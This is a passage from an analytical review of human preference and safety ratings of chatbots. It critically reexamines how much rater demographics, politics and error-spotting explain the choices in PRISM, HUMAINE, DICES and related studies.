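The clearest sign of this comes from fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair came from two related models, either GPT-5 and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Two readers picked the same story only 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An earlier study using the same criteria included stories by people and by 2023 models, including many weak ones. In that study, the average of several readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.27 for five readers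 in the new study.

The researchers think the quality gaps had become so small that readers chose by personal taste. They argue that the readers weren't simply careless, because they worked at a steady pace and most readers' overall choices matched their judgments on at least one specific quality, such as engagement or empathy. But a reader who picks a story on a whim may then credit it with more empathy, which weakens this consistency as evidence. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. Seven people tossing coins would all get the same result about once in 60 tries, so three is only slightly more than chance would produce.

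Raters agreed much more in *FACES* (2026), where they clearly preferred one system. Three people compared responses from an emotional-support system and a competitor on two sets of conversations. The emotional-support system won 75% of the comparisons on the first set and 70% on the second, while the competitor won about 14% on each. Kappa was 0.62 and 0.58, compared with 0.04 for overall preference between the stories.

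So agreement depends on how much the responses differ in quality, and raters could still agree almost unanimously when comparing a strong model with a weak one. It is harder to say whether agreement in ordinary chat has fallen as models improved, because the story study used forced choices where the earlier one used ratings, and people have long disagreed about fiction. Forced choices also make indifference look like disagreement, a problem HUMAINE avoided by allowing ties. A proper test would give the same raters pairs of responses from older models and pairs from newer ones, all answering the same everyday prompts.

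Replacing human raters with language models would hide how much people disagree. In 98% of pairs in the story study, a language-model judge preferred the model trained for step-by-step reasoning, while human readers gave that model 55% of their votes. In MultiPref, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an automatic judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

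### Noticing errors

Raters catch gross failures. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. As an attention check, they sometimes included a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. That is about as high as agreement gets in preference judgments, but workers only had to notice that the response was about the wrong thing.

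Factual errors are harder to agree on. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, and a separate group give the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5. On another chance-corrected scale, agreement was 0.94 about whether a response had refused the request and 0.64 about factual errors, the lowest of the ten. They estimated that refusals lowered the overall score most, and that factual errors and departures from information given in the prompt lowered it much less.

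The low weight for factual errors may partly reflect how badly crowdworkers identified them. The estimate relied on errors the workers had marked, and they missed some and marked others that weren't there. Mistakes of that kind make any predictor look weaker than it is. The low weight is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people care little about accuracy, despite what they say in surveys. It also doesn't measure how raters would respond to an error they had seen.

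To test what makes errors hard to see, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. They also checked a subset of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the response sounded confident. The workers found errors in cautious responses more often than normal, although the researchers found them less often. Responses that sounded more confident also received better overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers knew what they were testing and say that their checks were not strictly unbiased, and the models they used are now very old. However, the finding that people miss more errors in confident responses doesn't obviously depend on the model, and newer models' errors may be harder to spot.

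Workers' overall impressions also affected their judgment of the facts. They marked the misplaced responses as more likely to contain factual errors, though placing a response under the wrong question does not make its statements false. The same effect may explain a result that Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite from earlier work on HelpSteer2, where raters' judgments of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgments of overall quality. Raters may be rewarding accuracy, but they could equally be assuming that the response they like is the accurate one.

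When most raters believe the same confidently stated error, the analysis treats their agreement as a sign of response quality. Therefore, even if demographics explain little of the variation in ratings, that doesn't show that raters agree on what is true.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations for factual errors, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, and the chatbot's responses contained factual claims in only 12. Nine of those 12 included at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user chose the response with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, and the conversations date from late 2023. But about three quarters of them contained no factual claims to check,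 so accuracy could rarely have decided which response the user chose.

Whether raters notice an error depends on what they know. One user in the sample, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the chatbot until it made something up. Most raters would have accepted the same answer. Such knowledge may sometimes vary with education, age or country, so demographics could predict raters' choices even when they all want the accurate response. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, received correct replies and considered them propaganda. When people dispute the facts like this, their politics or religion may affect which responses they judge to be accurate.

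## Nationality, religion, gender and age in the PRISM ratings

PRISM is a good dataset for testing whether nationality or religion affects which replies people prefer. Its raters differed widely in both, and Kirk and colleagues steered many of the conversations towards subjects on which people disagree. Group differences should therefore be larger in PRISM than in ratings of everyday conversations, such as requests for recipes or help with an email.

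### How PRISM collected its ratings

The study ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. After the background survey, each rater was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Most raters held close to six, for a total of 8,011 conversations.

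The rater began each conversation by writing a prompt, which up to four chatbots, drawn at random from a pool of 21, answered. The rater then moved a slider for each response from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the rater couldn't see. The chatbot with the highest score continued the conversation, and from the second turn on the rater compared two of its responses. Comparisons between chatbots therefore use only the first turn.

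Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would influence the scores less and raters would not tire. The chatbots often wrote more. In the data they reanalysed for *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the median opening response had 57 words and that 13% of responses broke off mid-sentence because they hit a length limit. The chatbots ranged from leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, to much weaker ones, so raters often had an obvious reason to prefer one response over another.

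Two samples, one matched to the US census and one to the UK census by age, gender and ethnicity, supplied at least 300 raters each. The rest came through 33 studies, one per country. Some groups are small. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study with 530 of the same people, includes a table that lists 106 raters aged 65 or over and 21 non-binary raters among the original 1,500. Of the 1,500, 65% described themselves as white.

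### What people chose to talk about

Because raters wrote their own prompts, Kirk and colleagues first checked whether different people ask about different things. They used a language model to convert each opening prompt into numbers representing its meaning, then used an algorithm to group similar prompts into 22 topics. About 30% of prompts fit no topic. For each topic, they ran a regression that used the rater's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and the type of conversation, to predict whether a prompt belonged to it.

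Of the 638 demographic coefficients in these regressions, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so background affects what people ask. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to bring up gender and LGBTQ+ identity. Compared with raters under 25, those aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel and less about relationships and finding a job. Black raters asked less about climate change than white raters did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region.

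These differences leave most of the choice of topic unexplained. R² averaged 0.03 across the 22 regressions, ranging from 0.008 for questions about AI to 0.11 for questions about relationships. These figures overstate how much demographics explain, because the regressions also included conversation type, which had a strong effect on topic.

The regressions also can't always show which demographic label matters. Raters from the Middle East were much more likely to ask about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% gave their religion as Jewish. Their interest could come from nationality, religion, ethnicity, or living near a war that had begun weeks earlier.

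A second analysis found 273 small groups of prompts that asked nearly the same thing, with an average of 3.8 prompts each. In 84% of these groups, the people asking were at least as mixed in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as a random group of the same size. Under a stricter definition of similarity, one of the largest groups was 14 versions of "Does God exist?". Half came from religious raters and half from non-religious raters, and every region was represented. The less mixed groups were mostly about local politics, with white Americans asking about gun laws and white Britons asking about Brexit and Scottish independence.

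The 84% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the groups are small. Two or three people would have to be very similar to rule out chance as the reason they were grouped together. But the larger groups do suggest that people from very different backgrounds ask chatbots many of the same questions.

### How a difference in topic can look like a difference in taste

Even modest differences in topic can change a ranking. Suppose that every rater in the world agrees on the following invented scores:

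| | Questions about recipes | Questions about abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 70 | 50 |
| Chatbot B | 66 | 66 |

If 30% of Americans' questions are about abortion and the rest are about recipes, A averages 64 among Americans and comes second to B. If only 10% of other people's questions are about abortion, A averages 68 among them and comes first. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that Americans prefer B and everyone else prefers A.

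Something like this could easily happen in PRISM, because the chatbots' strengths varied by subject. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues therefore ranked the chatbots using a subset of 1,246 raters who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This keeps one group from having more controversial conversations than another, but one group could still spend them on abortion and another on Israel and Palestine.

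### Rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues ranked the chatbots with a method related to the one Google first used to rank web pages. It models a person who starts with one chatbot and keeps meeting randomly chosen challengers. The person switches to each challenger with a probability equal to the share of comparisons it won against their current chatbot. A chatbot's score is the share of time the person would spend with it in the long run. Two responses rated within five points of each other count as a tie.

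The method compares responses within a conversation, so it matters little if some raters are more generous than others. Putting all raters on a common scale first barely changed the order of the chatbots. Average scores also differed very little between demographic groups, which suggests that the group effect in PRISM is small.

The regional rankings of the 21 chatbots seem at first to show a sizeable group-by-response interaction. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US raters than it did overall. Two models moved seven places, a third of the ranking: Meta's llama-7b was lower in Asia, and mistral-7b, from the French company Mistral, was higher in Africa.

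However, random groups of raters also produce different rankings. Kirk and colleagues drew 100 raters at random 1,000 times. Samples of that size were so noisy that preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten chatbots. A sample of 100 is probably about the right comparison for Asia or Africa, because the US and UK samples included at least 600 of the 1,500 raters, leaving at most 900 for all other regions combined.

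In a sample of 100 raters, noise could move a chatbot roughly two or three places in the ranking. Each chatbot would answer about 95 opening prompts and face up to three rivals each time. The standard error of its win rate would be between 3 and 5 percentage points, depending on how strongly the three results are correlated. If the chatbots' true win rates were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, they would be 1.5 points apart, so the standard error would be about two to three times the gap between neighboring chatbots.

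The seven-place shifts are also among the largest of many. With 21 chatbots and about eight regions, about 168 regional ranks could differ from the overall ones. The largest of 168 random errors is usually nearly three times the standard error, or roughly five to nine places in this example. So the shifts in Asia and Africa are about as large as the biggest that noise alone would produce. Noise would move chatbots with closely matched win rates even more easily.

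The US result is less likely to be noise because it comes from at least 300 raters, but PaLM 2's drop may still reflect what Americans asked about. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots in the middle of the table also changed places when the same ratings were combined in other reasonable ways. One could test the regional shifts properly by drawing many random groups of the same size as the Asian group and counting how often any chatbot moved seven places.

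### When two people rate the same response

Topic can't explain differences in ratings when different people rate the same response to the same prompt. PRISM wasn't designed to produce such cases, but Kirk and colleagues found 40 in which at least two people had typed identical prompts and received identical responses. The highest and lowest scores in each case differed by 35 points on average.

For comparison, in 44 cases a rater received the same response twice, usually from two versions of one model. The two scores differed by only 6 points on average, with a median difference of 1 point. But the duplicates appeared in the same turn, so the rater could see that they were identical. The scores would probably have differed more if the rater had scored the duplicates on different days.

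Three PRISM participants wrote "Hello" to Claude, received the same courteous reply, and scored it 24, 100 and 1. Kirk and colleagues take such cases as evidence that people's preferences differ even in the same context. But the three raters may have used the slider differently, or some may have had better alternatives on the screen.

These cases can't show whether demographics matter either. Twenty-six of the 40 involve only two raters, and many are greetings. In one of the few where religion might matter, a chatbot answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", and three raters scored the answer 71, 17 and 17. Measuring the gap between believers and non-believers on that one answer would take hundreds of raters.

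### What the R² of 0.06 refers to

Kirk and colleagues report one R² for the scores themselves, 0.06, from a regression of scores on features of the response. It is the share of variance in scores that those features explain, so it does not measure how much rater demographics explain. Longer responses, numbered lists and a closing question were associated with higher scores. Line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" were associated with lower ones.

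The regression left out which chatbot wrote the response, and Kirk and colleagues recommended that later work separate the effects of chatbots, raters and conversations. Chen and colleagues did much of this. They compared only responses within the same conversation, which removes any influence of the rater's generosity and the prompt's difficulty. The chatbot's identity and the response's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the remaining variance. Adding twelve features of the text, including length, formatting and refusals, raised this to 25.6%.

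About a quarter of the variation within a conversation therefore follows from things that raters, on average, reward in the same way. Differences between people can't account for all of the other three quarters. A chatbot that is good on average still gives some poor answers, and twelve simple measures of the text would miss many of them. If it invents a fact in reply to one prompt, the lower rating counts as unexplained variation even if every reader would have marked the answer down.

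### Do demographic labels improve predictions?

Neither the main results of the PRISM study nor the 2026 reanalyses discussed here report how much of the variance in overall scores age, gender, nationality and religion explain. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, with a prediction exercise. If groups want different things from a response, a model given the rater's group should predict more accurately which response the rater will score higher.

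The analysis covered the 1,309 PRISM raters who had at least four conversations, split into ten groups. A model learned from nine groups which response features and chatbots people tend to prefer, then predicted how raters in the tenth would order the responses they had seen. Without any information about the rater, it ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A second version let the importance of each feature depend on the rater's demographics and experience with AI, so it could learn, for example, that older raters care more about length.

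Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval −0.85 to −0.26). In the version planned before the results were seen, which added demographics without AI experience, accuracy fell by 0.32 points (95% interval −0.68 to 0.04). A better prediction method that used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

More information can make predictions worse when there is little to learn from it. A model that estimates separate preferences for many groups, each with limited data, will pick up some chance patterns, which cause errors when it predicts the preferences of new people. Demographics may therefore still have an effect, but any effect on these features was too small for the model to learn from about 1,200 people.

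To illustrate what "too small" means, suppose that two equal groups of raters leaned opposite ways, 60–40 and 40–60, on one pair of responses in ten. Knowing the rater's group would add 10 points of accuracy on those pairs and one point overall. The planned analysis would very probably have detected a gain that large, provided that the disagreement concerned something in the model's inputs.

The model's features were crude. They covered length, lists, refusals, positive tone and similar properties, but not whether a response was religious or took a political side. If Christian raters preferred replies that mentioned faith, the model could not have learned this. The exercise is good evidence that demographic groups don't differ much in how they weigh length or formatting, but poor evidence about the content of answers on religion or abortion, where the differences ought to be largest.

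*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides less direct evidence. It reanalysed PRISM's safety ratings, in which raters said how safe their favourite response had been. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to a mixed model reduced the variance between raters by 2.73%. Adding the rater's cultural zone instead (countries grouped by their answers to a worldwide survey of values) reduced it by 1.42%. Both improved the model significantly (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003).

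Those percentages are shares of the variance between raters, so they would be smaller as shares of the total variance. They also measure only the tendency of some groups to give higher safety ratings in general, which can't change a choice between responses.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models, which learn from such ratings, on 25 overlapping parts of PRISM and tested what predicts how well a reward model fits a given pair of responses. The identity of the chatbots mattered most. Information about the rater was only modestly predictive, although PRISM records 77 pieces of it, covering much more than demographics.

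If one small group had very unusual preferences, reward models trained on everyone should fit that group's choices badly, and information about the rater would predict the fit well. The modest result suggests that no such group stands out in PRISM. PRISM could still contain two large groups with opposite preferences, because a reward model would fit both about equally badly.

When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the analysis on Community Alignment, one demographic label did stand out. Reward models did much worse on unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these raters came from a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The gap may therefore reflect how they joined the study rather than their education. PRISM has a similar weakness with nationality, since it recruited raters from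 each country outside the US and UK through a separate study.

### Letting one group choose the chatbot

A small demographic effect could still matter if one group made the choice for everyone. Kirk and colleagues simulated this separately with the US and UK samples. In each round, they drew a panel of raters, chose the chatbot with the panel's highest average score, and imposed it on the whole population. They then measured the average score that people gave the chosen chatbot and how often people rated it highest in the opening turn.

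Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers then looked at how well each panel's choice served everyone and, for the restricted panels, the people left out.

Small random panels were more likely than large ones to choose a chatbot that people liked less. Panels that excluded a group tended to leave that group worse off. For the US population as a whole, mixed panels did better than panels of men of the same size, in that they were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. This doesn't show how much better they did, since even a tiny advantage at every level would be enough.

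Oddly, panels of white Americans seemed to serve the US population as a whole better than representative panels did, although non-white people were worse off. This could happen if the population's overall favourite was especially popular with white raters, because a white panel would then pick it more reliably. The result could also be due to chance, since the US simulation rests on about 300 people, only some of whom were non-white.

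Different groups asked about different things, but this matters less in this simulation, because a chatbot that handles women's questions badly will serve women badly even if men would have given its answers the same low scores. The simulation therefore supports including different groups when choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would rate the same responses differently.

Kirk and colleagues also found that, in the US sample, even the best chatbot came first in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

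The 45% does not by itself show deep disagreement, because the best chatbot could have stayed below 50% even if every rater had wanted exactly the same things. Each chatbot usually had three rivals, so an average one would come first about 25% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, extended to choices among four, a chatbot that beats each of three equally strong rivals 71% of the time would come first in 45% of such contests. The figure also counts conversations rather than raters, so someone who usually liked the winning chatbot best still counts against it in a conversation where it gave a dull answer.

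## Age, ethnicity and politics in the HUMAINE comparisons

PRISM had few raters in many of its groups and did not ask about politics. HUMAINE recruited about fifteen times as many people and selected them partly by political party, so it can test whether Democrats and Republicans, or people in their twenties and people over 55, prefer different chatbots.

The three HUMAINE authors work for Prolific, which supplies people to evaluate chatbots for the companies that build them. Prolific therefore stands to gain if developers believe they need raters from many demographic groups. This is a reason to check how well the data support the conclusions, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

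### How raters compared the chatbots

Petrova and colleagues divided their sample into 22 groups, or strata. The US and the UK each had three age bands and four ethnic groups, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. A young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three strata, so each comparison by that person counts toward all three. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Raters chose their own topic and saw two anonymous chatbots side by side. The software sent each message to both, and the rater had to complete at least three turns before judging. The median conversation had six. Raters then answered five questions, choosing one chatbot or a tie each time:

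- Which did the task and reasoned better?
- Which communicated better?
- Which adapted better to the conversation?
- Which was more trustworthy, ethical and safe?
- Which was better overall?

The 28 chatbots ran on default settings, without PRISM's 50-word limit, and raters watched the text appear in real time, so the length and speed of responses could influence their choices.

Sending identical messages makes each comparison fair, but as in PRISM, groups could still rank the chatbots differently because they asked about different things.

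Within each stratum, an algorithm chose the pairs of chatbots whose winner it rated hardest to predict, so the pairs weren't random either. This ranks chatbots efficiently, but it fills the data with close contests, where a small difference between groups can change the winner.

### The statistical model

Petrova and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and lets each chatbot's strength vary with the rater's demographic labels. When a rater compares chatbots A and B, A's advantage is

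advantage = (baseline A − baseline B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

The baseline is a chatbot's strength before any demographic adjustment. The adjustments are the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps their combined effect on the same scale as the effect of a single label. The probabilities of the three possible answers are then

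P(A wins) = e^advantage / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−advantage / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators. The tie parameter ν has a separate value for each of the five questions. For two evenly matched chatbots, a ν of 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time, and a ν of 3.7 gives ties 65% of the time.

Suppose A's baseline is 0.10 above B's and ν is 0.22. A rater whose adjustments are all zero would choose A about 50% of the time and B about 41%. If Americans over 55 have an adjustment of −0.09 for A and +0.08 for B, the difference of −0.17, divided by √3, is about −0.10. This cancels A's lead, so these raters would choose each chatbot 45% of the time.

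The model also estimates from the data how large the adjustments tend to be, using one scale parameter each for age, ethnicity and politics. If chatbots' strengths hardly vary with party, the scale for politics will be small and the model will pull all the political adjustments towards zero. This makes chance differences in small groups less likely to be mistaken for real ones.

Before any data are added, the model assumes that each scale averages 1/12. At that value, two age groups would typically differ by about 5 percentage points in how often they prefer one of two evenly matched chatbots, leaving out ties. By the rule for converting gaps, age would then explain about 0.2% of the variance in those choices. The model assigns only a 5% chance to a scale three times as large, which would imply typical gaps of about 14 points and a share of about 2%. The model therefore starts by assuming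 that demographic differences are small, though thousands of comparisons can override that assumption.

Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population to produce the overall ranking. They describe these as census weights, but neither country's census records party affiliation, so the political weights must come from elsewhere. Weighting also can't correct for differences between Republicans who do paid online studies and other Republicans.

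The model has no term for the individual rater, so differences in personal taste are left in the unexplained remainder along with noise. This means the effects of age and politics can be compared with each other but not with the effect of individual taste. Adding a rater term would have helped little, because the study's 119,890 answers come from 23,978 comparisons, barely more than one comparison per person.

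### Age and the rankings

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. A DeepSeek chatbot came second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok came next, with closely overlapping margins of error.

Models shifted by an average of 2.8 places in the rankings between age groups, compared with 1.5 between political groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups. Petrova and colleagues' main example is Magistral Medium, which ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the older group in both countries.

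Some of this movement must be chance. With about 2,200 comparisons in a group and 28 chatbots, each chatbot takes part in roughly 160. Its raw win rate in that group would have a standard error of about 4 points, enough to move it several places where scores are close. The model's estimates are steadier than raw win rates because they also use data from the other groups.

But chance should affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics about as much as those by age, since the strata are similar in size. The average shift for age is about twice as large, which suggests that at least part of the age difference is real. The model shrinks the ethnic and political adjustments more heavily, but only because the data showed less of a pattern there. Magistral Medium also fell in both countries, which would be less likely if its popularity with younger people were due to chance, though the researchers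 probably picked it because its fall was unusually large.

It is less certain whether raters differ more by politics or by ethnicity. *HUMAINE* (2025), a post that accompanied an earlier round with 27 chatbots, describes disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, the opposite order from the later paper. It also says that demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking, while the later paper stresses that a single leaderboard is insufficient.

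### What an eight-place drop could mean

The paper reports group differences as ranks, so converting them to win rates requires assuming how far apart the chatbots are. If their win rates were evenly spaced from 65% down to 35%, neighbouring chatbots would be 1.1 percentage points apart, and Magistral Medium's eight-place drop in the UK would be about 9 points. With equal numbers of younger and older raters, age would then explain about 0.8% of the variance in choices between Magistral Medium and an average rival. For the four-place drop in the US, age would explain about 0.2%.

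If the win rates instead ran from 75% to 25%, the UK drop would be about 15 points and the share about 2%. In the real table, the gaps are wide at the top and narrow lower down, so a fall of eight places among the lower ranks would be a much smaller drop in win rate.

Even the 2% figure comes from an example the researchers chose to illustrate disagreement. The average shift of 2.8 places would be only 3 to 5 points under the same assumptions. A developer choosing between Magistral Medium and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a product aimed at students might still want to know about a gap of that size.

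The cause of the age difference is unclear. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger and older people may have different ideas of what AI should do. Younger people may also ask about different things, have more experience with chatbots, or care more about speed. The model has no terms for these differences, so the age adjustments include any effects they have.

### Ties

Older raters were also more likely to call a tie. On the question of which chatbot was better overall, the tie rate was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues correctly call this a 29% rise in indecisiveness, but the absolute difference is 2.8 percentage points. In a sample split equally between these two age groups, age would explain 0.2% of the variance in who called a tie.

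The age difference was larger for task performance, where ties rose from 32% to 39%. That difference would explain 0.5% of the variance. For communication style, ties stayed between 17% and 20% at every age.

Petrova and colleagues think older people find it harder to tell chatbots apart by how well they do the task. But older people could also be more willing to click "tie" when they see a small difference, which wouldn't mean that they prefer different chatbots. The pairing algorithm could contribute too, because it ran separately in each stratum and may have given older raters more closely matched chatbots to compare.

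The question about trust, ethics and safety produced ties 65% of the time. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were equally safe, because a rater who has compared two recipes, for example, has little basis for saying which chatbot is more ethical. A language model classified 72% of the conversations as requests for information, and the most common subjects included health, sports, technology and cooking.

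The five answers aren't independent evidence either. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* later found that a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variance across them. People seem to form an overall impression of which chatbot they liked and let it influence the other answers.

### Combinations of age, ethnicity and politics

The model adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. An older Republican gets the adjustment for being older plus the one for being Republican, with no further adjustment for being both. To check this assumption, Petrova and colleagues calculated the tie rate for every combination of two labels, such as each American age group within each party, and measured how far it was from the rate expected from the two labels separately.

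These departures, called interactions, accounted for between 7% of the variance (for age and politics in the US) and 50% (for politics and ethnicity in the UK). These percentages are much larger than the other shares, but they refer to the variance between the groups' average tie rates, not the variance in individual judgments. For example, American raters fall into nine combinations of age and party, so that calculation uses nine numbers.

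In the US, interactions between age and ethnicity accounted for 41% of the variance in tie rates between groups, but the average interaction was only 1 percentage point. About 11% of comparisons ended in ties, so interactions of that size explain roughly 0.1% of the variance in whether an individual calls a tie. The analysis looked only at ties and did not measure which chatbot anyone prefers.

Chance could explain much of even this. In a combination with 500 observations, a tie rate of 11% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the average interaction for any pair of labels in the US. The highest share, 50%, comes from a table with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. Their tie rate would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the largest interaction in that table was 8.5 points. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that small groups may have inflated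 the British figures.

### The later estimate of 1%

*The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026, with 51 chatbots and 23,707 people. Prolific now says that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, a change of emphasis from an earlier paper that presented age as a blind spot in AI development. This conclusion goes against Prolific's interest in selling demographically balanced samples, although the company now plans to study raters' psychology instead.

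Demographic group predicted about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in optional comments, a measure of engagement. This figure isn't the share of variance in their choices.

Prolific sorted 48,864 votes by how closely the rater's answers to the four specific questions agreed with their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the answers favoured the same chatbot. In 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In 17%, at least one answer favoured the losing chatbot.

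These patterns had almost no relation to demographics. Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it, as with a correlation, gives something like a share of variance, here about 0.25%. But two groups could decide in the same way and still prefer different chatbots.

Prolific also says that win rates for the same pair of chatbots differ by 25 to 40 points between these patterns of judgment, far more than they differ between demographic groups. This comparison unfairly favors the patterns, because they come from the same set of answers as the vote, whereas a rater's age is known beforehand. Prolific acknowledges that the patterns describe judgments rather than predict them.

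Prolific's attempt to predict which chatbot a rater would choose is more relevant. Prolific predicted 66% of choices correctly using features of the conversation, such as length, flattery and how well the response met the user's goal. Adding the rater's profile or past judgments didn't help. This agrees with the reanalysis of PRISM in which demographic labels didn't improve predictions.

An accuracy of 66% corresponds to an R² of only about 0.10 when choices are evenly balanced, because guessing already gets 50% of them right. The 66% therefore can't be compared directly with the 65% of variance explained by the single factor, though Prolific suggests the two figures match for a reason. Choices would also have been harder to predict if the later rounds still favoured close contests.

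Rankings in the new data did differ between countries. DeepSeek's chatbots and Qwen's leading chatbot ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific describes the chatbots that ranked higher in the US as stronger on substance and those that ranked higher in the UK as stronger on style. It attributes the shifts to a slight difference in preference, averaged over thousands of votes.

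### Politics in everyday and political conversations

Party may matter little in HUMAINE because raters seldom had a reason to think about politics. Their instructions were to choose a topic relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. A Republican and a Democrat may agree about two marathon training plans but disagree about two answers on gun control.

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous responses from 24 chatbots on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The researchers supplied the questions, so differences in ratings between parties can't come from what people chose to ask.

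Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the chatbots leaned towards Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a stronger lean, and saw it in chatbots from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in chatbots from seven. Both groups saw nearly all the responses to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. People rated Google's chatbots closest to neutral and saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's.

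So party had more effect on how much slant people saw than on which direction they saw it in. But people can see a slant without disliking it. In one example, a chatbot from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty, while a Google chatbot instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. A Democrat who opposes the death penalty could agree that the first answer leans left and prefer it for that reason.

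When the study's researchers instructed chatbots to be neutral, people saw less slant, rated the answers as better and said they would be more likely to use the chatbot. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. Calculating how much of the variance in preferences party explains would require knowing how much the parties differed in their preferences, as well as in the slant they perceived.

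The chatbots available at the time also limited partisans' choices. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put 46 policy questions from a survey of American voters to a range of chatbots and placed the chatbots and the voters on one left–right scale. Strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every chatbot scored below zero, on the Democratic side. If both responses in a comparison lean left, a Republican can at best pick the one that leans less.

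xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on that scale, on average. Yet Harrison reports that Americans of both parties rated xAI's chatbots as the second most left-leaning. A chatbot's answers to survey questions may therefore be a poor guide to how its longer responses strike readers.

Both HUMAINE and the slant study hid the chatbots' names, which removes another way for politics to affect judgments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning Republicans that a chatbot might lean left, and Democrats that it might lean right, made it less persuasive. People who know which company made a chatbot may have similar suspicions, so party could influence which chatbot they use even if Republicans and Democrats would like the same responses in a blind test.

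## Demographic effects in ratings of safety and offensiveness

Researchers using PRISM and HUMAINE can't fully separate what groups asked about from what they liked. Datasets in which people from every group rate the same text avoid this problem. In the largest of these, raters judge whether a text is unsafe, offensive or polite.

However, these ratings include the tendencies of groups and individual raters to score all responses higher or lower, which cancel out when people choose between responses. Demographic differences may therefore look larger in these ratings than they would in choices by the same people.

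### The DICES conversations

The provocative conversations in DICES come from a corpus of about 8,000. Aroyo and colleagues designed the larger set, with 990 conversations, to compare raters in the US and India. In the smaller set of 350, about 22% of the conversations were about race, 14% about politics and 10% about gender, and experts considered more than 40% of the conversations benign. For this set, Aroyo and colleagues sought equal numbers of Americans from each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and 104 raters remained after the exclusions for poor work.

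A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions about the conversation. This rule magnifies differences in strictness between raters. If the answers were independent, a rater with a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each question would rate 15% of conversations unsafe, and a rater with a 3% chance would rate 39% unsafe. Overall, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

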